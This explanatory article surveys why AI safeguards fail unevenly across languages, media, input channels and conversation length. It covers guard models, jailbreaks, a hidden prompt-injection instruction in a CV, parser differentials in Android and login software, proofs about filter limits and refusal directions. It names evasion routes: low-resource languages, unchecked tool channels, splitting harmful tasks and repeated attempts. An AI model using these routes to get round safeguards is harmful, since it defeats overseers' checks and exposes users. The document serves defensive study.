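# Uneven AI safeguards across kinds of input, and how attackers exploit them

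## What it means for safeguards to be uneven

A large language model is a computer program that generates text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models, as do AI agents, which connect a model to tools so that it can search the web, send email or run code. Some of what the models can do is dangerous if misused, so developers add safeguards, which are any measures meant to stop a model from producing harmful content or taking harmful actions.

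Safeguards are uneven when they stop a harmful request in one form but let it through in another. A model may refuse a question typed in English but answer the same question when it appears in a rarer language, in a photograph, or late in a long conversation. A *kind of input* here means a class of inputs defined by length, language or encoding, medium, origin, or place in a conversation. The *weakest path* into a system is the kind of input on which its safeguards fail most often. Attackers choose what they send, so a system's protection against them depends largely on its weakest path. Ordinary users have no reason to look for that path and may never come across it.

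Some official definitions are narrower. *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), covers technical measures that keep users from getting harmful information or actions from a system. This excludes attacks in which the user is the victim, which make up a good part of the problem.

### The layers, and one request passing through them

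Developers rarely rely on a single safeguard. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes systems that combine safety-trained models with input and output filters and other monitors, an approach known as defence in depth. It also finds that attackers still succeed at a high rate.

Refusal training, the layer inside the model, teaches it to decline harmful requests and is present wherever the model is used. Guard models are separate classifiers, usually smaller than the main model, that label its inputs, outputs or actions as safe or unsafe. Limits on tools restrict what an agent can do regardless of the text it has read, for instance by requiring a person to approve a payment. Some developers add a slower layer that analyses patterns of misuse afterwards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) lists this analysis alongside refusal training and classifiers that block requests during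 a conversation. The outer layers can change while the model stays the same. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the company offers one underlying model under two names. Fable is open to all users and has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards, while organisations must apply for access to Mythos.

A dull example shows where each layer sits. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, a guide for programmers who build agents, features a shop's support assistant and a customer who wants to cancel an order. With every check in the guide switched on, the request would travel like this:

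1. A guard model reads the customer's message. In OpenAI's example it looks for maths homework, which a support desk has no business doing. The cancellation passes.
2. The main model reads the message along with the shop's instructions. Refusal training has nothing to act on here, so the model produces a call to the cancellation tool, with the order number.
3. A check on the tool examines that call, and the run pauses until a person approves it.
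4. The tool cancels the order and returns a line of text confirming this. Another check can examine the line before the model reads it.
5. The model writes a reply, and an output guard model reads the reply before the customer does.

The input check also runs at the same time as the main model by default, according to OpenAI's *Guardrails*, the documentation for the same software. The model may therefore have already used a tool when the check flags the input, unless the programmer has set the model to wait for the check to finish.

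Two checks that each miss 10% of harmful actions will together miss only 1% if their errors are independent. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) tested combinations of checks on 560 agent actions that should be blocked, counting an action passed to a human reviewer as caught. Two language models serving as judges each missed 10.5%, and together they missed 5.2%, compared with the 1.1% expected from independent errors. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (Karne, 2026) likewise found that guard models and the main model tend to miss the same requests. In Yang's test, a set of 174 fixed text-matching rules missed 13.4% alone but only 1.3% when combined with one of the judges, about what independent errors would produce. A second check of a different kind therefore seems to add more protection than a second check of the same kind, at least on familiar material.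 The rules alone missed 52.9% of the harmful actions in a collection about cloud systems and other infrastructure, which they had not been written for. The test also did not include attackers who adapt to the checks.

### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

A jailbreak is a user input that gets a model to break its own safety rules. Anthropic distinguishes minor jailbreaks, which unlock only behaviour that was probably harmless anyway, from narrow harmful ones and from universal ones, which unlock a whole class of harmful behaviour.

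A prompt injection is a set of instructions placed in content that a model reads, such as a web page or email, to make the model act against its user's or developer's wishes. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model to score CVs, one of which contains hidden text from the applicant telling the model to approve it. The recruiter has done nothing wrong and may never notice the hidden text.

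David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, traces the weakness to how the models work. A database can keep commands separate from data, but a language model receives both as one run of text, with no built-in line between them, and predicts what follows. Developers can lower the risk by training a model to respect such a line or by marking outside content as data. David C doubts that these measures will ever eliminate the risk, and so recommends fixed limits on what the system can do, enforced by ordinary software. Unlike the text-matching rules in Yang's experiment, which can miss a new phrasing, these limits do not depend on how an attacker words the request. For example, an agent with no access to a payment tool cannot pay anyone.

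### Five differences between inputs

Five differences between inputs matter for what follows:

- length, from a single line to hundreds of pages;
- language or encoding, meaning the language of the words and the way in which characters represent them;
- medium, such as plain text, an image, a sound recording or an office document;
- origin, above all whether the text came from the user or from a tool's output;
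- conversation turn, that is, whether the input opens a conversation or comes after many exchanges.

*UNIGUARD* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026) uses a different division, sorting the material a guard model may have to judge along six dimensions, including how many agents are involved and which written policy applies.

The differences also combine. For example, a tool can return a photographed page of Welsh in the twelfth turn of a conversation. Suppose a developer distinguishes three lengths, twenty languages, four media, two origins and two positions in a conversation. That makes 960 combinations, and a test of short English questions covers one.

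### Three causes

An easily overlooked cause of uneven safeguards is that the guard model and the main model may interpret the same input differently. Suppose a shop makes no deliveries in April and uses a guard model to enforce this rule. A customer asks for delivery on 03/04. The guard model reads the date as 4 March and allows the request, but the main model reads it as 3 April and books the delivery. Each model acts correctly given how it read the date. Security engineers call this kind of mismatch between two programs a parser differential.

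A model may also be able to handle kinds of input that its refusal training didn't cover. Suppose a developer uses only English examples to train the shop's assistant to decline maths homework. The assistant can also do algebra in Welsh, because its general training included Welsh text. It may then decline an exercise written in English but solve one written in Welsh.

Guard models can have the same problem. Pham and colleagues tested Qwen3Guard-Gen-0.6B, a small guard model built to judge prompts and replies. Its F1 score, which combines the share of unsafe items caught with the share of alarms that are correct, was 85 out of 100 on one set of prompts but 10 on records of agents' actions. The two tests contain different cases, so the difference in format may not explain the whole gap, but a score of 10 means the guard is nearly useless on those agent records.

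Finally, a channel may have no check at all. Suppose the shop's homework check reads each customer's message, and a customer asks the assistant to look at the note attached to an order. The note contains an equation to solve. The assistant fetches the note with a tool and solves the equation, and the homework check never runs on the note. This can happen even when every part of the system works as documented. In OpenAI's software, input checks run on the user's initial input and only for the first agent in a chain. Tool checks cover functions that the programmer defines, but they don't cover hosted tools and some built-in ones.

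The three causes can look identical from outside, because in each case a request that should have failed goes through, but they need different repairs. More refusal training will not fix a guard model that reads the wrong date, and improving the guard model does nothing for a channel where nobody has installed it.

### Why an average misleads

The usual measure of an attack's effect is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that succeed. Suppose a developer measures it on five kinds of input and gets 1%, 1%, 1%, 2% and 15%. (These numbers and those in the rest of this passage are invented.) The average is 4%, but an attacker who knows which kind has the weakest safeguards can send only that kind and succeed 15% of the time.

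Knowing in advance is not even necessary. An attacker who tries each kind once, with independent results, gets through at least once about 19% of the time. Repetition makes the gap between the average and the weakest path plainer still. The chance of at least one success in *n* independent attempts, each with probability *p*, is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

This is about 34% for ten attempts at the average rate of 4%, and about 80% for ten attempts on the weakest path.

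The average can also fall when the developer works on the wrong paths. If the developer halves the four low rates and leaves the fifth alone, the average falls to 3.5%, but the attacker still succeeds 15% of the time. Cutting the fifth rate from 15% to 5% lowers the average to 2% and the attacker's success rate to 5%. A test set of mostly short English questions makes the problem even harder to see, because it gives the weakest path very little weight.

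The 80% figure assumes that attempts are independent, but real attempts are not. Some requests are much harder to get through than others. Suppose that on the weakest path, half of all requests have a 30% chance of success per attempt and the other half never succeed. One attempt still succeeds 15% of the time on average, but ten attempts at the same request succeed only about 49% of the time, because repetition doesn't help with the second half. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) therefore treats the chance of success per attempt as an unknown quantity with a spread of possible values. However, in an adaptive attack, the attacker revises each attempt in response to the defence, so the tenth may have a much better chance than the first. A developer who notices a run of failed attempts can end the series early by closing the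 account.

Published attack success rates are hard to compare without knowing how many attempts each one allows. Some measure the share of single attempts that succeed, and others measure the share of scenarios in which an attacker succeeds within a set number of attempts. The same system could have a rate of 15% by the first measure and 80% by the second.

### Measuring a guard model

Judging how well a guard model works requires both its unsafe recall, the share of unsafe inputs it flags, and its false-positive rate, the share of harmless inputs it wrongly blocks. Some papers, such as the guard-model benchmark *TRACE* (2026), report the complement of recall, the false-negative rate, which is the share of unsafe content labelled safe.

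Most guard models produce a score, and the developer sets a threshold above which the system blocks. Lowering the threshold raises both recall and the false-positive rate. A guard that blocks everything has perfect recall but is useless, because it also blocks every safe item. A fair comparison of guards therefore holds one of the two rates fixed. *Iris Content Guard* (2026) sets each guard's threshold so that the guard flags at most 5% of safe items. At that limit, Iris Content Guard catches 78.6% of harmful requests and 93.2% of harmful responses. It catches only 61.1% of requests about chemical weapons, so here too the overall figure hides a weaker category.

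When harmful requests are rare, even a 5% false-positive rate can mean that most blocked requests are harmless. In another invented example, 100 of 10,000 requests are harmful, and a guard has 80% recall and a 5% false-positive rate. It blocks 80 harmful requests and 495 harmless ones, so about six of every seven blocked requests are harmless.

Developers sometimes knowingly accept that a safeguard will block harmless queries. When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, it blocked almost all biology queries and passed them to a less capable model, according to its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). Anthropic feared that Fable 5 could help someone develop a biological weapon, and judged that a broad block was better than delaying the release for everyone by weeks or months. As a result, people asking about their own lab results were also sent to the less capable model. An update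 in August cut these diversions by about 85% in Anthropic's testing, but that figure does not by itself show whether recall, the share of dangerous queries caught, changed.

False positives can be as uneven as misses. A guard that blocks every message in a language it handles badly has perfect recall in that language, but it shuts out all of the language's speakers. Pham and colleagues warn of this outcome for users whose language or context differs from a guard's training data.

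## Evidence from ordinary software: programs that read the same input differently

Many ordinary programs have read the same input differently, as a guard model and a main model did with the delivery date. Security researchers have documented such mismatches since at least 2000, and they can often find the exact cause because they can read the programs' code.

### Parsers and parse trees

A parser is the part of a program that turns a string of characters into a structure, called a parse tree, that the rest of the program can use. Given 8 − 3 − 2, for example, a parser must determine which subtraction comes first. One parser may build (8 − 3) − 2, which equals 3, and another may build 8 − (3 − 2), which equals 7. Neither parser reports an error, but the programs that rely on them then use different numbers.

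This is the simplest form of parser differential. In *A Survey of Parser Differential Anti-Patterns*, Ali and Smith (2023) start from a model that fits it, in which two parsers accept the same language *L* (a set of valid inputs) but build different trees for some input *w* in *L*. Many of the 18 known cases they then examine do not fit the model.

The survey includes only cases whose root cause could be established with confidence from public information, and only a few of each kind. It therefore shows which causes exist, but not how common each is. It has eight categories, and a case can belong to more than one.

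| Root cause | Example | How the readings differed |
|---|---|---|
| Programming bug | Apple's iOS, 2020 | After a malformed comment, one parser skipped text that another one used. |
| Ambiguous end of a field | Internet Explorer, 2003 | One part of the browser stopped reading a web address early and displayed a trusted site's name. Another part read the whole address and loaded a different site. |
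| Stacked formats | Zoom chat, 2022 | The server and the receiving app grouped invalid bytes into characters differently, so one message became two. |
| Different canonical forms | F5 network equipment, 2020 | Two servers simplified the same web address by different rules, so the inner server acted on an address that the outer one had not checked. |
| Ignored meaning | GitLab, 2020 | The outer server ignored a header that changed the type of a request, and the inner server obeyed it. |
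| Duplicate entries | JSON, a common data format | The format permits two values under one name without settling which one counts. |
| Human reader | PDF malware, 2022 | A file's name looked like part of a message from the PDF software, so a person could take the file for a verified one. |
| Ambiguous specification | Email addresses | Three specifications apply, and parsers disagree about underscores in host names. |

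The Zoom and iOS inputs broke the rules of their formats, so *w* was not in *L*, and the problem arose because both parsers accepted it anyway. The Zoom case also contradicted an older assumption that errors pass only from a lower format to a higher one. Zoom's server copied the faulty characters into a new message, and the receiving app then had to parse them again.

In the GitLab case, comparing parse trees would have revealed nothing, because the servers differed only in how they interpreted the header. In the F5 case, the difference arose when each server converted the address to a canonical form, the single standard version that a program substitutes for equivalent inputs before checking them. Ali and Smith therefore propose comparing the meaning and the converted text as well as the trees.

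Each program in such a pair can look free of bugs when tested alone. For example, when a web address gives two values for the same item, the Go programming language's standard package returns the first, while Django, a toolkit for building websites, returns the last. Both behaviours are documented, and the difference becomes dangerous only when somebody uses one program to check requests meant for the other.

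People who build a system from several components tend to assume, often without noticing, that all its parsers read the same input the same way. Sergey Bratus, a computer scientist at Dartmouth College, made this point in Farrow's *Interview with Sergey Bratus* (2020). He added that automated testing for disagreements between parsers, known as parser differentials, was far behind automated testing for memory errors. Real programs often have no tidy parse tree to compare. Ali and Smith, for example, found one that parsed its input with a text-search command.

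### Android Master Key

An Android app is a ZIP archive with the developer's cryptographic signature, which the phone uses to confirm that nobody has changed the contents. In 2013 Bluebox Security announced a flaw, since patched, that let an attacker change the contents while the signature still appeared valid. Jay Freeman (saurik) explained the cause in *Exploit (& Fix) Android "Master Key"* (2013). Android used one program to verify the archive and another to load files from it, and each had its own parser.

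1. A package could contain two files with the same name. The ZIP format allows this and has no rule about which file counts.
2. The verifier, written in Java, stored each file under its name. A later file replaced an earlier one with the same name, so the verifier checked only the last.
3. The loader, written in C, kept both files and used the first one that matched.
4. The phone could therefore check the developer's original file and then run a different one, which the developer had never signed.

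Either rule would have been safe if both programs had followed it.

The consequences could be serious because a phone's system software carries its manufacturer's signature, and an app with that signature can do whatever the system can. The flaw's entry in the US National Vulnerability Database, *CVE-2013-4787 Detail*, lists Android 1.6 to 4.2 as affected. Bluebox estimated that 99% of devices were vulnerable. Google told Bluebox that it had found no app in its store that exploited the flaw, and it began to block such apps. On other app sites, however, the security company Symantec found malware that exploited it, as saurik (2013) reports in *Android Bug Superior to Master Key*.

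That article describes another flaw in the same pair of parsers. The verifier read certain lengths above 32,767 as negative numbers, so the two programs could look for a file's contents in different places. Google had introduced the error in 2010 with a change meant to fix a similar mistake. *Yet Another Android Master Key Bug* (saurik, 2013) describes a third flaw. A ZIP archive records the length of each file's name in two places, and the two programs relied on different ones. The repair saurik published rejects any package in which the two lengths differ.

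Each of these patches removed one disagreement between the two parsers but left both in place. The patches also spread slowly. Bluebox reported the original flaw to Google in February 2013, Google's own Nexus devices received a fix in July, and many other devices still had no fix when the third flaw became public.

Android's developers eventually had one parser handle the package data, according to *The Seven Turrets of Babel* (Momot, Bratus and colleagues, 2016). The Android Open Source Project explains that the original signature scheme left parts of the archive unprotected and made the verifier process a lot of data before verifying it. Android 7.0 introduced a new scheme to address this. Older devices ignore the new signatures, so apps that run on them still need the old kind.

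### Web requests and logins

Many websites place a front-end server, which checks and forwards requests, in front of the back-end server that answers them. The two must agree on where each request ends. HTTP, the protocol browsers and web servers use, has had two ways to mark the end of a request. If a request contains both and the servers follow different ones, the back end may treat the tail of that request as the start of the next. The front end has then forwarded a request that it never checked as a separate request. Security engineers call this HTTP request smuggling and have known about it since 2005.

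A front end can prevent this attack by rewriting every request in one unambiguous form before forwarding it. HTTP/2, a newer version of the protocol, determines length differently, which rules out most variants. Defences in existing software may also be better than the long history suggests. When Grenfeldt and colleagues tested web servers and proxies in 2021, most front ends could in practice hinder all the attacks then known.

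Two parsers inside one program can also read the same input differently. In many organisations, staff sign in once to reach many applications. A central server issues a signed message that names the user, and each application checks the signature. GitHub's *Sign in as anyone* (2025) describes how ruby-saml, an open-source library that applications written in Ruby can use for this check, relied on two different parsers within a single check. The library took the user's details from one parser and compared them with a digital fingerprint from the other. It confirmed a signature in a separate step. Both steps could succeed while referring to different parts of the message, so the signature no longer guaranteed the user's name. An attacker with one valid signature from an organisation could log in as any of its users.

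The advisory from GitHub Security Lab lists two such flaws. The library's maintainer learned of them in November 2024 and fixed them in March 2025. GitHub had started planning a defence against one when the discovery of the other made that defence useless.

The fix kept both parsers because removing one would have broken applications that depend on the library. A program with two parsers can still be secure if it acts on exactly the data it has verified. GitHub concluded that this code would have been secure with both if it had taken the fingerprint from the part of the message whose signature it had already checked.

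The repair has been as untidy as Android's. NVD's *CVE-2025-66567 Detail* records that the fix was incomplete in versions up to 1.12.4 and that version 1.18.0 solves the problem. As of August 2026, Ubuntu's *CVE-2025-66567* (2025) still listed the copy in one supported release as needing evaluation.

Conversion to a canonical form also failed in the same library. When libxml2, a shared component, received invalid input, it could return an empty string, and ruby-saml continued as if the conversion had succeeded, according to INCIBE's *CVE-2025-66568* (2025), an alert from Spain's national cybersecurity institute. SimpleSAMLphp's *Signature bypass vulnerability* (2025) traces forged logins in a library for another programming language to a bug in libxml2. Sharing a component removes one source of disagreement, but every program that uses the component inherits its bugs. Trojanowska-Korepta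 (2026), in *CVE-2025-54419*, attributes a flaw in Node-SAML, another login library, partly to a parser differential.

### Language-theoretic security

Language-theoretic security (LangSec) treats such flaws as design failures that telling programmers to be more careful will not fix. Momot and colleagues recommend that developers define valid input exactly, using the simplest formal grammar possible. A program should then check the whole input against that grammar before doing anything else with it. Momot and colleagues also recommend that programs reject invalid input instead of quietly correcting it, contrary to the old internet maxim "be liberal in what you accept".

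To estimate how much this would help, Momot and colleagues reviewed 47 vulnerabilities that OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, disclosed between January 2015 and June 2016. They judged that better design of this kind would have prevented 35 (about 74%). That figure covers all faulty input handling, not only parser differentials, and advocates of the method made these judgments in hindsight. Still, the other 12 were mostly errors in cryptography or in the timing of simultaneous operations, so reading input correctly appears to have been the larger problem even in an encryption library.

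Giving two components the same parser is the safest approach when they must agree. Dejector, a filter for database queries, reuses the grammar of the database it protects, so it works only with that version of the database's parser.

Simple formats also have a mathematical advantage, which Sassaman, Patterson and colleagues connect to security in *Security Applications of Formal Language Theory* (2011). Theorists rank formal languages by how powerful a machine must be to recognise them. Deterministic context-free languages rank near the bottom. They allow nesting, such as brackets within brackets, but a parser can read them from left to right without guessing. Given any two grammars of this class, an algorithm can decide whether they describe the same language, but for context-free grammars in general this problem is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can solve it in every case.

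A tester can still try inputs one by one, and if there is an input that only one of the grammars accepts, the tester will eventually find it. But after a million failed attempts, no general method can determine whether a later one will succeed. Some pairs of grammars can be proved equivalent, but for others the search would never end. Many everyday formats are more complex still, because they contain fields that give the length of other fields. Sassaman and colleagues classify any format in which one value determines the structure of another part as more complex than the context-free languages.

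Ali and Smith add that two grammars can accept the same inputs but build different trees from them, as the two subtraction parsers do. An algorithm can determine whether any two context-free grammars accept the same inputs and build the same trees. It adds brackets to each grammar's rules so that every string displays its own tree, then compares the bracketed languages. The result is less useful in practice because real parsers accept invalid input and attach meanings that no grammar describes.

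Sassaman and colleagues apply the theory to intrusion detectors, programs that watch the input to a vulnerable program and try to catch attacks. A detector must interpret the input as its target does, at least in every respect that an attacker could exploit. Making the detector more sophisticated can backfire, because it becomes harder to prove that the two interpretations match. They conclude that adding a detector to a vulnerable program is not a viable solution, since the original vulnerability remains. That seems too severe as practical advice, since they grant that a detector may help against well-known attacks.

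### How far the comparison holds for AI

A guard model that reads input before a main model is in much the same position as an intrusion detector. It can predict what the main model will do only if both read the input the same way. The software cases suggest looking for malformed input that both models accept, long text that one model reads only in part, and conversions applied to only one model's input. They also show why testing the two models separately cannot establish that the pair is safe.

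Much of an AI system is ordinary software, and the same remedies apply directly to those parts. A developer can extract the text from a document once and give both models the same result. An agent's tool calls usually follow a strict format, so the program that checks a call and the tool that carries it out can share a parser. Canonical forms may also help with free text, but this needs to be tested. The category of human readers applies to AI systems too, since people and models can read the same office document differently.

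The comparison with ordinary software is weaker where models interpret the input. No grammar defines valid English, so a guard model cannot simply reject everything else, and no specification settles whether 03/04 is in March or April. Momot and colleagues consider it impossible to build equivalent parsers for an ill-defined language.

The theorem about undecidable grammars does not directly apply to language models either. It concerns strings of unlimited length, while a language model accepts only a limited amount of text, so in principle two models could be compared on every possible input. In practice there are far too many inputs to check. With a vocabulary of 100,000 pieces of text, there are 10⁵⁰ possible inputs of just ten pieces.

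Using the same reader for a safeguard and the system it protects also has a drawback in AI that it doesn't have in signature checking. Android's verifier only had to confirm that a file was unchanged, so reading the package exactly as the loader did would have had no drawback. A guard model has to judge whether a request is harmful. If a developer uses the same model as both guard and main model, their interpretations of a request will probably differ less, but they may also make the same errors of judgement. Karne and Yang found overlapping misses, which suggest that this drawback is real.

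The comparison fits worst inside a single model. A model that declines an exercise in English and solves it in Welsh may have fully understood both versions. Sassaman and colleagues' theory excludes the equivalent case in software, where two programs decode a message correctly and then act on it differently, because the fault is not in the parsing. A model also contains no written specification of what to refuse that an engineer could check its behaviour against. Fixing the third Android flaw took only a few lines of code that compared two lengths, whereas a developer who finds a gap in refusal training must train the model further or put another safeguard around it.

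## Theoretical arguments for why safeguards fall behind abilities

A developer who finds a gap in refusal training can train the model further or add a safeguard outside it, such as a filter. Theorists have raised doubts about both. One argument is that refusal training will keep missing kinds of input that the model can handle. Several proofs show limits on what an outside filter can catch.

### Mismatched generalization

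A language model gets most of its abilities from pretraining, in which it learns to predict a huge amount of text in many languages, formats and styles. Refusal training comes later and uses far fewer examples. The model may therefore understand requests in forms it never learned to refuse. For example, a shop's AI assistant might refuse to do homework when asked in English but do it when asked in Welsh. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) traces this idea, called mismatched generalization, to Wei and colleagues (2023). They also described competing objectives, in which a request makes a model's training to be helpful conflict with its training to be safe. This conflict can arise with any kind of input, so it explains less about why safeguards are uneven.

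Mismatched generalization leads to testable predictions. Refusals should fail most often on kinds of input that the model understands well but that refusal training rarely included. Failures should matter less on inputs the model barely understands, because it cannot answer them usefully. Adding refusal examples in Welsh should improve refusals in Welsh but do little for photographs. Making a model larger should not by itself make it safer, because wider pretraining adds kinds of input it can understand without adding refusal examples.

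*Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* (Slutzky, Slor and colleagues, 2026) directly tests whether safety carries over to new tasks as well as ability does. Its agents learned by imitating either a careless teacher, which carried out tasks and ignored safety, or a careful one, which also avoided or handled risks. In one experiment, a small language model learned chores in a customer database, such as creating an account, and the careful teacher would warn the user about an invalid email address. On tasks from training, the model imitated both teachers about equally well, with errors of 15.8 for the careless teacher and 16.5 for the careful one. On new tasks, these errors rose to 16.9 and 25.9 respectively. In simulated drone flights to new destinations, the error was about 25 for the careless teacher and 145 or 194 for careful ones, depending on the kind of risk.

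Slutzky and colleagues do not put this down to a shortage of safety training. They argue that safe behaviour depends on the task in a more complicated way. Suppose a drone's destination moves by a metre. The direct route hardly changes, but the safe route may now have to pass on the other side of a no-fly zone. A standard measure of this sensitivity is the Lipschitz constant. If *f* gives the best behaviour for each task *Q*, the constant is the smallest number that the ratio

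‖*f*(*Q*₁) − *f*(*Q*₂)‖ / ‖*Q*₁ − *Q*₂‖

never exceeds for any two different tasks. Functions with a large constant are generally harder to learn from examples. For a simple class of control problems, and under technical conditions, Slutzky and colleagues prove that the constant with safety requirements is at least *c* times the constant without them. The factor *c* can be arbitrarily large. In some cases it is below one, and the theorem then doesn't show that safety is harder, although in their numerical estimates the safe constant was consistently the larger. The work covers only learning by imitation, and it varies the task rather than the language or medium of a request.

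Other experiments with agents found that safety can carry over. *Reassembling Distributed Risk* (2026) set up several defences with 55 file-handling tasks, then tried them on eight other sets of tools, including databases and online shops. Without a defence, attacks succeeded in 41.0% to 63.4% of cases, depending on the model. One existing defence lowered this to between 15.9% and 33.6%, and the paper's own method, ReDiR, lowered it to between 0.0% and 6.8%, so how far safety carries over depends heavily on the method. *Shortcuts and Boundaries* (2026) trained agents to respect limits on what they had permission to do. The agents also respected limits worded in new ways, and limits that differed between accounts, which training had not included. Training on the work alone made agents better at permitted work but also increased their violations, which fits the first half of mismatched generalization,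 that ability can spread without safety. The success of the safety training counts against the idea that safety cannot follow.

### Proofs about filters outside the model

A filter is any program outside a model, such as a guard model, that blocks some of the model's inputs or outputs. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) argue in *LLM Censorship* that no filter can reliably judge meaning. They start from Rice's theorem, which shows that no algorithm can correctly answer a question such as "does this program ever delete a file?" for every possible program. Language models read and write programs, so a filter that has to judge those programs by what they would do when run faces the same undecidable problem.

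The theorem assumes unlimited memory and inputs of any length. Glukhov and colleagues concede that it does not technically apply to real computers, but say the long struggle with computer viruses suggests that the practical problem is also hard. Their second result, for texts of limited length, assumes that the model follows a user's instructions about how to express its answers, and that the filter does not know how the user can interpret a text. If the filter must block any text from which some user could recover harmful content, it has to block everything or nothing.

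*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) works out when a perfect filter is possible, meaning one that blocks every forbidden output and passes every permitted one. If a model can produce any text, a perfect filter exists exactly when some algorithm can decide whether a text breaks the policy. Such an algorithm exists for a ban on listed phrases but not for a ban on all false statements of arithmetic. If outputs have a maximum length, a perfect filter always exists in principle, because there are finitely many texts to classify, but no general procedure constructs one for every length. This does not contradict Glukhov and colleagues' second result, because Amer and colleagues assume a fixed list of forbidden texts, while Glukhov and colleagues let whether a text is forbidden depend on what the reader knows.

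Glukhov and colleagues also argue that harmless parts can add up to a harmful whole. Suppose a pupil wants the shop's assistant to solve an equation and asks for one sum at a time. A price calculation might need any of these sums, so a filter has no reason to block them. Better judgement of single messages would not help, because each message is harmless. The argument assumes that the user knows how to divide the problem and combine the answers, so it applies less to users who don't. Glukhov and colleagues recommend ordinary security measures such as access controls and monitoring of users. Anthropic's after-the-fact analysis of misuse patterns is one such measure.

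The most technical argument starts from the difference in computing power between filters and the models they protect. *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* (2026) explains that filters have to answer quickly and with little computation, while the model can reason at length. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, add that a filter as powerful as the model would itself need checking, and that a developer who trusted it could use it in place of the model. They prove that for any sufficiently varied source of harmless prompts, there is a model and a source of harmful prompts for that model such that no filter much faster than the model can tell the harmful prompts from the harmless ones.

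The proof assumes that nobody can do certain calculations much faster than a set time, and that the filter cannot inspect the model's inner workings. Ball and colleagues also prove that a more powerful filter can fail if the model cooperates with the attacker, for instance by sharing a secret key.

The result establishes that such a model exists, but it does not show that any product now in use has the flaw. Ball and colleagues grant that the model they construct may be contrived, but argue that flaws that first looked artificial have later caused real losses, such as the theft of more than $60 million from a system on the Ethereum blockchain in 2016. Quanta Magazine's popular account, *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025), goes further than the theorem and concludes that the result should hold for any system protected by filters. In another version of the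 abstract, Goldwasser, Kreuter and colleagues limit the main claim to input filters with less computing power than the model.

Safeguards can also check outputs, and an output filter sees both the question and the answer. Ball and colleagues agree that such filters are trivial to build when harm is easy to recognise. A solved equation, for example, is visible in the reply. Their second theorem concerns outputs whose harm neither the model nor the filter can check directly, which might include a business plan that cuts costs by subtly steering a company away from certain clients. In some such cases, even a filter that runs for longer than the model cannot tell a malicious model's outputs from a safe model's. Output filters therefore help more with harm that is plain from the text than with harm that emerges only when somebody acts on it.

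### What the proofs leave open

These are worst-case results, and none of them predicts how often a filter will fail in ordinary use, where failures can be very rare. Amer and colleagues show that, for any policy and any fixed pattern of outputs, there is a filter that passes nothing forbidden and blocks permitted outputs as rarely as one likes. It classifies a large but finite set of common outputs correctly and blocks everything else. But if the policy is undecidable, no single algorithm can build the right filter for every such set.

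A low error rate in ordinary use gives little protection against people who choose their inputs. Amer and colleagues express this as a simple bound. If attackers account for a share *α* of all uses, obtain a forbidden output with probability *σ*, and cause a loss of at least *λ* each time, the expected loss per use is at least

*α* × *σ* × *λ*.

In a hypothetical case where one use in 1,000 is hostile and 20% of hostile uses succeed, a million uses would produce about 200 harmful outputs, even if the filter made no mistakes with other users. If an attacker knows the weakest path, the success rate *σ* is the rate on that path.

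A monitor can stop every forbidden action without stopping any permitted ones if the developer can list the forbidden actions and the monitor observes every action in time to stop it. This formally supports David C's advice to rely on fixed limits in ordinary software. Enforcement becomes difficult again when the harm is in the content of a permitted action, such as the text of an email that an agent is allowed to send.

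A safeguard can also read the model's internal state, which *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) describes as a rich source of information that outside guards miss. Ball and colleagues' theorems do not cover this approach because they assume the filter cannot access the model's inner workings. Ball and colleagues themselves conclude that judgement has to be part of the intelligent system.

*Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* (2025) found that existing filters can often block most known jailbreaks. NIST, the US standards agency, also sees value in imperfect safeguards. Its scientist Apostol Vassilev published a proof in May 2026 that no finite set of safeguards withstands every adversarial prompt, but the proof gives attackers no method for finding the prompts that work. Vassilev recommends constantly searching for weaknesses, updating safeguards frequently and preparing to recover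 quickly. The aim is to make new attacks require more resources than attackers have, which only works if the weakest path also becomes harder to attack.

### Evidence for a shared refusal mechanism

Research on models' internals gives some reason to doubt that models must learn refusal separately for every kind of input. As a model processes a request, each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. Researchers average these over harmful requests and over harmless ones, then subtract one average from the other to get a direction in the space of activations. Earlier work, mainly on English, found that one such direction largely controls whether a model refuses.

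Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, tested whether other languages share the refusal direction found in English. They translated harmful and harmless English requests into 13 languages. When they suppressed the English direction, models largely stopped refusing in the other languages too. Suppressing directions found in German, Chinese and Thai had much the same effect. This suggests that the languages share a refusal mechanism, since interfering with a mechanism specific to one language should have left the others mostly intact. *Who Bridges Safety?* (2026) supports this by showing that disabling the internal pathways that languages share weakened refusals far more than disabling randomly chosen pathways of the same size. Different subjects also seem to share the mechanism, since Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why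 Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, found that models which refuse one type of harm generally refuse others.

Without intervention, the models that Wang and colleagues studied still refused harmful requests very unevenly across languages. Llama 3.1 8B complied with 1.9% of harmful requests in English, 29.2% in Korean and 82.9% in Yoruba. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the models being worse at recognizing harmful requests outside English. The refusal directions of different languages run nearly parallel, but outside English the activations for harmful and harmless requests often lie closer together. Jain et al. (2024), in *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-Tuning?*, found a similar pattern for jailbreaks, whose activations lie closer to those of safe requests.

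The sharing has limits. Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, repeated the experiment on one model, Qwen2.5-14B, with three languages that have little training text.

| Language | Harmful requests complied with | After strengthening the English refusal direction |
|---|---|---|
| Belarusian | 24.7% | about 1% |
| Bashkir | 87.9% | about 41% |
| Tajik | 92.0% | about 43% |

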